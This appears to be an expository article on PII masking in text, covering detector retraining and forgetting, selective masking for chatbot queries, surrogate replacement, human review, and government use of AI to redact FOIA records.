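Switching from the first verifier to the second avoids 181 misses and adds 501 false alarms, or 2.8 for each avoided miss. Removing the verifier altogether avoids another 272 misses and adds another 1,027 false alarms, or 3.8 for each avoided miss. Avoiding a miss therefore adds more false alarms as the system masks more. Removing the verifier is worthwhile if exposing an identifier does at least four times as much harm as masking a harmless word, which is probably true of most students' names. The real number of false alarms may be lower, because the dataset labels only students' names and some of the words counted as false alarms are probably other people's names.

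A developer choosing by F1 would pick the first system, which scores 0.84 against 0.74 for the one with no verifier, even though the first misses almost five times as many identifiers. Ji and colleagues also report F5, which gives recall much more weight and on which the system with no verifier scores higher, 0.94 to 0.81.

Even with no verifier, 119 identifiers stayed readable. Adjusting a threshold can't recover identifiers that the model scores close to zero, or types of identifier it has no label for.

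### Retraining a detector

A detector can miss far fewer identifiers after training on text similar to what it will mask. With only written instructions and three examples, GPT-4o-mini missed 642 identifiers in the same essays. After training on 5,672 other essays from the same course, it missed 119, or 81% fewer, but its false alarms rose from 1,163 to 1,817. Microsoft's Azure service missed 228 and raised 8,160 false alarms. This result, like Privacy Filter's gains after training on SPY, applies to text from the same source as the training data.

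*ASC-PIE* (Hafez, 2026), a master's thesis at York University in Canada, reports an even larger gain. RoBERTa-large, a language model used here to classify tokens, had a recall of 0.307 when trained only on public datasets and 0.995 when trained on a larger collection that included synthetic examples. But the test texts also came from that larger collection. The public data had no examples of some identifier types in the test, so the model trained only on that data could not learn them.

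Retraining a detector on new types of PII can also make it miss types it used to detect. Hafez trained RoBERTa-large in three stages, each adding new types of PII. The first stage included names, email addresses and locations, and the second included payment cards, driving licences and national identity numbers. The model's F1 on the first-stage types was 0.963 after the first stage and zero after the second. After the third stage, its F1 was 0.994 on the newest types and zero on all the earlier ones.

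New training data can make a model miss identifiers it used to mask if the labels cover only the new type. Suppose a developer adds examples containing card numbers and labels only the numbers. In "Maria Riemann paid with 4111 1111 1111 1111", the training data then marks "Maria Riemann" as ordinary text, and the model learns not to mask names. An update meant to reduce misses could therefore expose every name, and a developer who tested only card numbers would see an excellent score.

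Hafez compared three remedies. Replay mixes examples from earlier stages into the new training data, which means keeping old text that may contain real identifiers. Distillation trains the new model to imitate the old one's output, so it needs no stored text. SPRINT-PP, Hafez's own method, doesn't need stored text either. It aims to treat words differently if they belong to an old type but the new labels mark them as ordinary text. These are the F1 scores after the third stage:

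| Type | No remedy | Replay | Distillation | SPRINT-PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Email address | 0 | 0.783 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Location | 0 | 0.628 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| Driving licence | 0 | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| National identity number | 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| All types from the three stages | 0.437 | 0.922 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

SPRINT-PP and distillation scored nearly the same overall, but SPRINT-PP took about a quarter less time to train. All three remedies did badly on national identity numbers, though round scores such as 0.400 and 0.500 suggest that the test contained very few of them.

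A developer can also avoid the problem by labelling all the old types in the new data, or by leaving the old detector unchanged and running a second one for the new types. Running two detectors takes more time and can add false alarms, but the first one keeps its ability to detect the old types.

### Masking only what a question doesn't need

Masking all the PII in text sent to a chatbot can make the answer useless. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a candidate suits a senior research post. If the masker hides the candidate's education and work history, the chatbot has no basis for judging the candidate. The paper proposes masking only the PII that the question doesn't need, such as the candidate's contact details. Its benchmark has 2,842 test items, each with a description of one or more people, a question, and a list of the details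 needed to answer it.

They compared three policies on 200 descriptions, with GPT-4o answering the questions. The privacy score is the share of PII masked. The usefulness score combines a language model's rating of each answer with the answer's similarity to the one GPT-4o produced from the unmasked text.

| Policy | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mask nothing | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mask all PII | 1.00 | 0.52 |
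| Mask only what the question doesn't need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The 0.83 score that makes selective masking look like a good compromise may assume perfect selection. The average test item contains 13.30 pieces of PII, and answering its question requires 2.28 of them. A system that always chose correctly would mask 1 − 2.28/13.30 = 0.83 of the PII, which matches the reported score.

The models tested were far from perfect at picking out the details a question needed. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.63 with a simple prompt and 0.72 with the best of the more elaborate ones, compared with 0.95 for people. These models all date from 2024, so newer ones probably do better. Masking a needed detail makes the answer worse, and leaving in an unneeded one sends it to the chatbot's provider.

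Even perfect selection sends about 17% of the PII to the provider by design. In the recruitment example, that would include the candidate's employers and degrees, which may be enough to identify the person.

### Hiding missed identifiers among surrogates

Placeholders make a missed identifier stand out. In "[NAME] called Maria Riemann about the results", anyone can see which name the masker missed. If the masker inserts a surrogate instead, as in "Alex Doe called Maria Riemann about the results", a reader can't tell which name is real. Carrell and colleagues proposed this method, called "hiding in plain sight", in 2012.

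In a 2020 study summarised by Ji and colleagues, Carrell and colleagues tested surrogate replacement on two collections of clinical text. They ran a masking tool from the research organisation MITRE and replaced the identifiers it found with surrogates. Expert annotators then acted as attackers and searched for real identifiers the tool had missed. On average they found only 26.8% of them, and 62.8% of the items they flagged as leaks weren't leaks.

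Suppose a text contains 1,000 identifiers and the masker has a recall of 0.95, so 50 real identifiers remain. At the rates in Carrell's test, an attacker would pick out about 36 items, of which 13 would be real. The attacker would find about the same number of real identifiers if recall were 0.987 and every missed identifier were obvious.

But all 50 are still readable. A neighbour who searches for "Maria Riemann" will find her, although if the name is common, the neighbour can't be sure it isn't a surrogate. An attacker can check some identifiers directly, for example by calling a phone number. An attacker could also run the same masking tool on the published text. The tool would mark most of the surrogates and probably skip the names it had missed the first time, so the attacker would know to look among the unmarked names. A language model trained on the text can also memorise a missed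 name, with or without surrogates around it. Differentially private training reduces that risk.

The choice of surrogates also affects measured leakage. Ji and colleagues cite BRATsynthetic, a method from Osborne and colleagues (2022) that varies surrogates using a random process called a Markov chain. With a detector that missed 5% of identifiers, document-level leakage was 94.2% with conventional surrogates and 57.7% with BRATsynthetic. Since the choice of surrogates can't change what the detector misses, the lower figure must leave out some identifiers that are still readable but hard to recognise as real.

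Surrogates make false alarms more harmful. If a masker mistakes "Newton" in "the Newton method" for a student's name, a placeholder at least shows that something is missing. A surrogate might turn the phrase into "the David method", and a researcher may not notice the error. Replacing names and numbers with surrogates also leaves indirect identifiers in the text. Removing those requires something like the iterative anonymiser tested in RAT-Bench.

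### Human review

People miss identifiers too, but few studies measure how many. Shen and colleagues recruited 25 graduate students with at least two years of research experience in privacy and data security. After training and a qualifying test, the students marked the PII in 500 items from the benchmark. Five students worked separately on each item.

| Texts | Average number of identifiers | Human F1 | Best model's F1 |
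|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 7.67 | 0.972 | 0.903 |
| Two people | 13.14 | 0.954 | 0.891 |
| Long texts about several people | 51.08 | 0.928 | 0.910 |

The students did better than the 2024 models, but only slightly on the long texts. An answer counted as correct only if it also gave the right type of PII and the right person, so these scores don't measure how many identifiers the students overlooked. If their recall was close to their F1 and their misses were independent, a student working alone would miss at least one identifier in about 46% of the two-person texts (1 − 0.954¹³·¹⁴).

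The students also had better working conditions than many professional reviewers. Their two-person texts averaged about 650 characters, while some reviewers of the Epstein files had a target of 1,000 pages a day.

Reviewers should check a text before the system inserts surrogates. The experts in Carrell's study found only about a quarter of the real identifiers hidden among surrogates, and a reviewer looking for identifiers the masker missed would have the same difficulty.

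The US government is now combining software with human review to redact public records. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from a federal agency, which may withhold private details and some other material. A September 2026 *Washington Post* investigation, summarised in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), found that Customs and Border Protection was acquiring an AI tool from Google, while the Interior Department was using tools from Microsoft and the Justice Department was using tools from Veritone. By the end of November, the health department was also testing AI, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026).

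Agencies have a strong reason to automate. They received a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in fiscal year 2025, a million more than a decade earlier, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. In 2024 a government advisory subcommittee called on the Justice Department to issue guidance on using AI for these requests, but the department hadn't done so by the end of September 2026.

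24matins' *L’IA va aider l’État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026) reports that at Customs and Border Protection, software will propose redactions and staff will make the final decision. Whether that reduces misses depends on what the staff read. If they only accept or reject the proposals, then like Ji's verifier, they can't catch anything the software missed. Suppose a file contains 1,000 private details and the software marks 950. Staff who check only the proposals and wrongly reject ten would leave 60 details readable. If they made the same ten mistakes but read the whole file and found half of the 50 details the software missed, they would leave 35. But reading the whole file takes up much of the time the software was meant to save.

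Agencies also can't set the software to mask as much as possible, because the purpose of the law is to make records public. Dent (2026) warns in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that AI may lead agencies to withhold even more information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's article proposes testing whether each use of AI helps to release as much information as the law allows, as quickly as possible. An agency could also plant seed samples and harmless text that resembles PII in test files to measure how much the software and staff together miss and over-redact.

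### Telling users what a masker misses

An operator can choose among these measures only if it knows what its masker tends to miss. Singh and Narayanan found that the developers of Piiranha, Presidio and StarPII cited accuracy, precision, recall and F1 and disclaimed responsibility for errors, but didn't describe any limitations in detail. They want developers to disclose their tests, the results and where the model fails, so that users can decide whether it suits their text.

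The model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, published a year later, provides much of what Singh and Narayanan asked for. The failures it lists involve unusual names, passwords in unfamiliar formats, spans that break up in long or heavily punctuated text, and over-redaction of public organisations and places. It also reports many poor test results. For example, a call centre that reads how often the model misses phone numbers with no nearby words to identify them could add a pattern-matching rule for phone numbers before exposing any callers.

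In the model card, OpenAI warns that the rate of missed identifiers may vary across demographic groups but doesn't measure by how much. It also doesn't report the share of documents in which at least one identifier remains after masking, and all its tests on ordinary prose use synthetic text. OpenAI advises users to test the model on their own kind of text before relying on it, and to keep human review in sensitive fields such as medicine and law.
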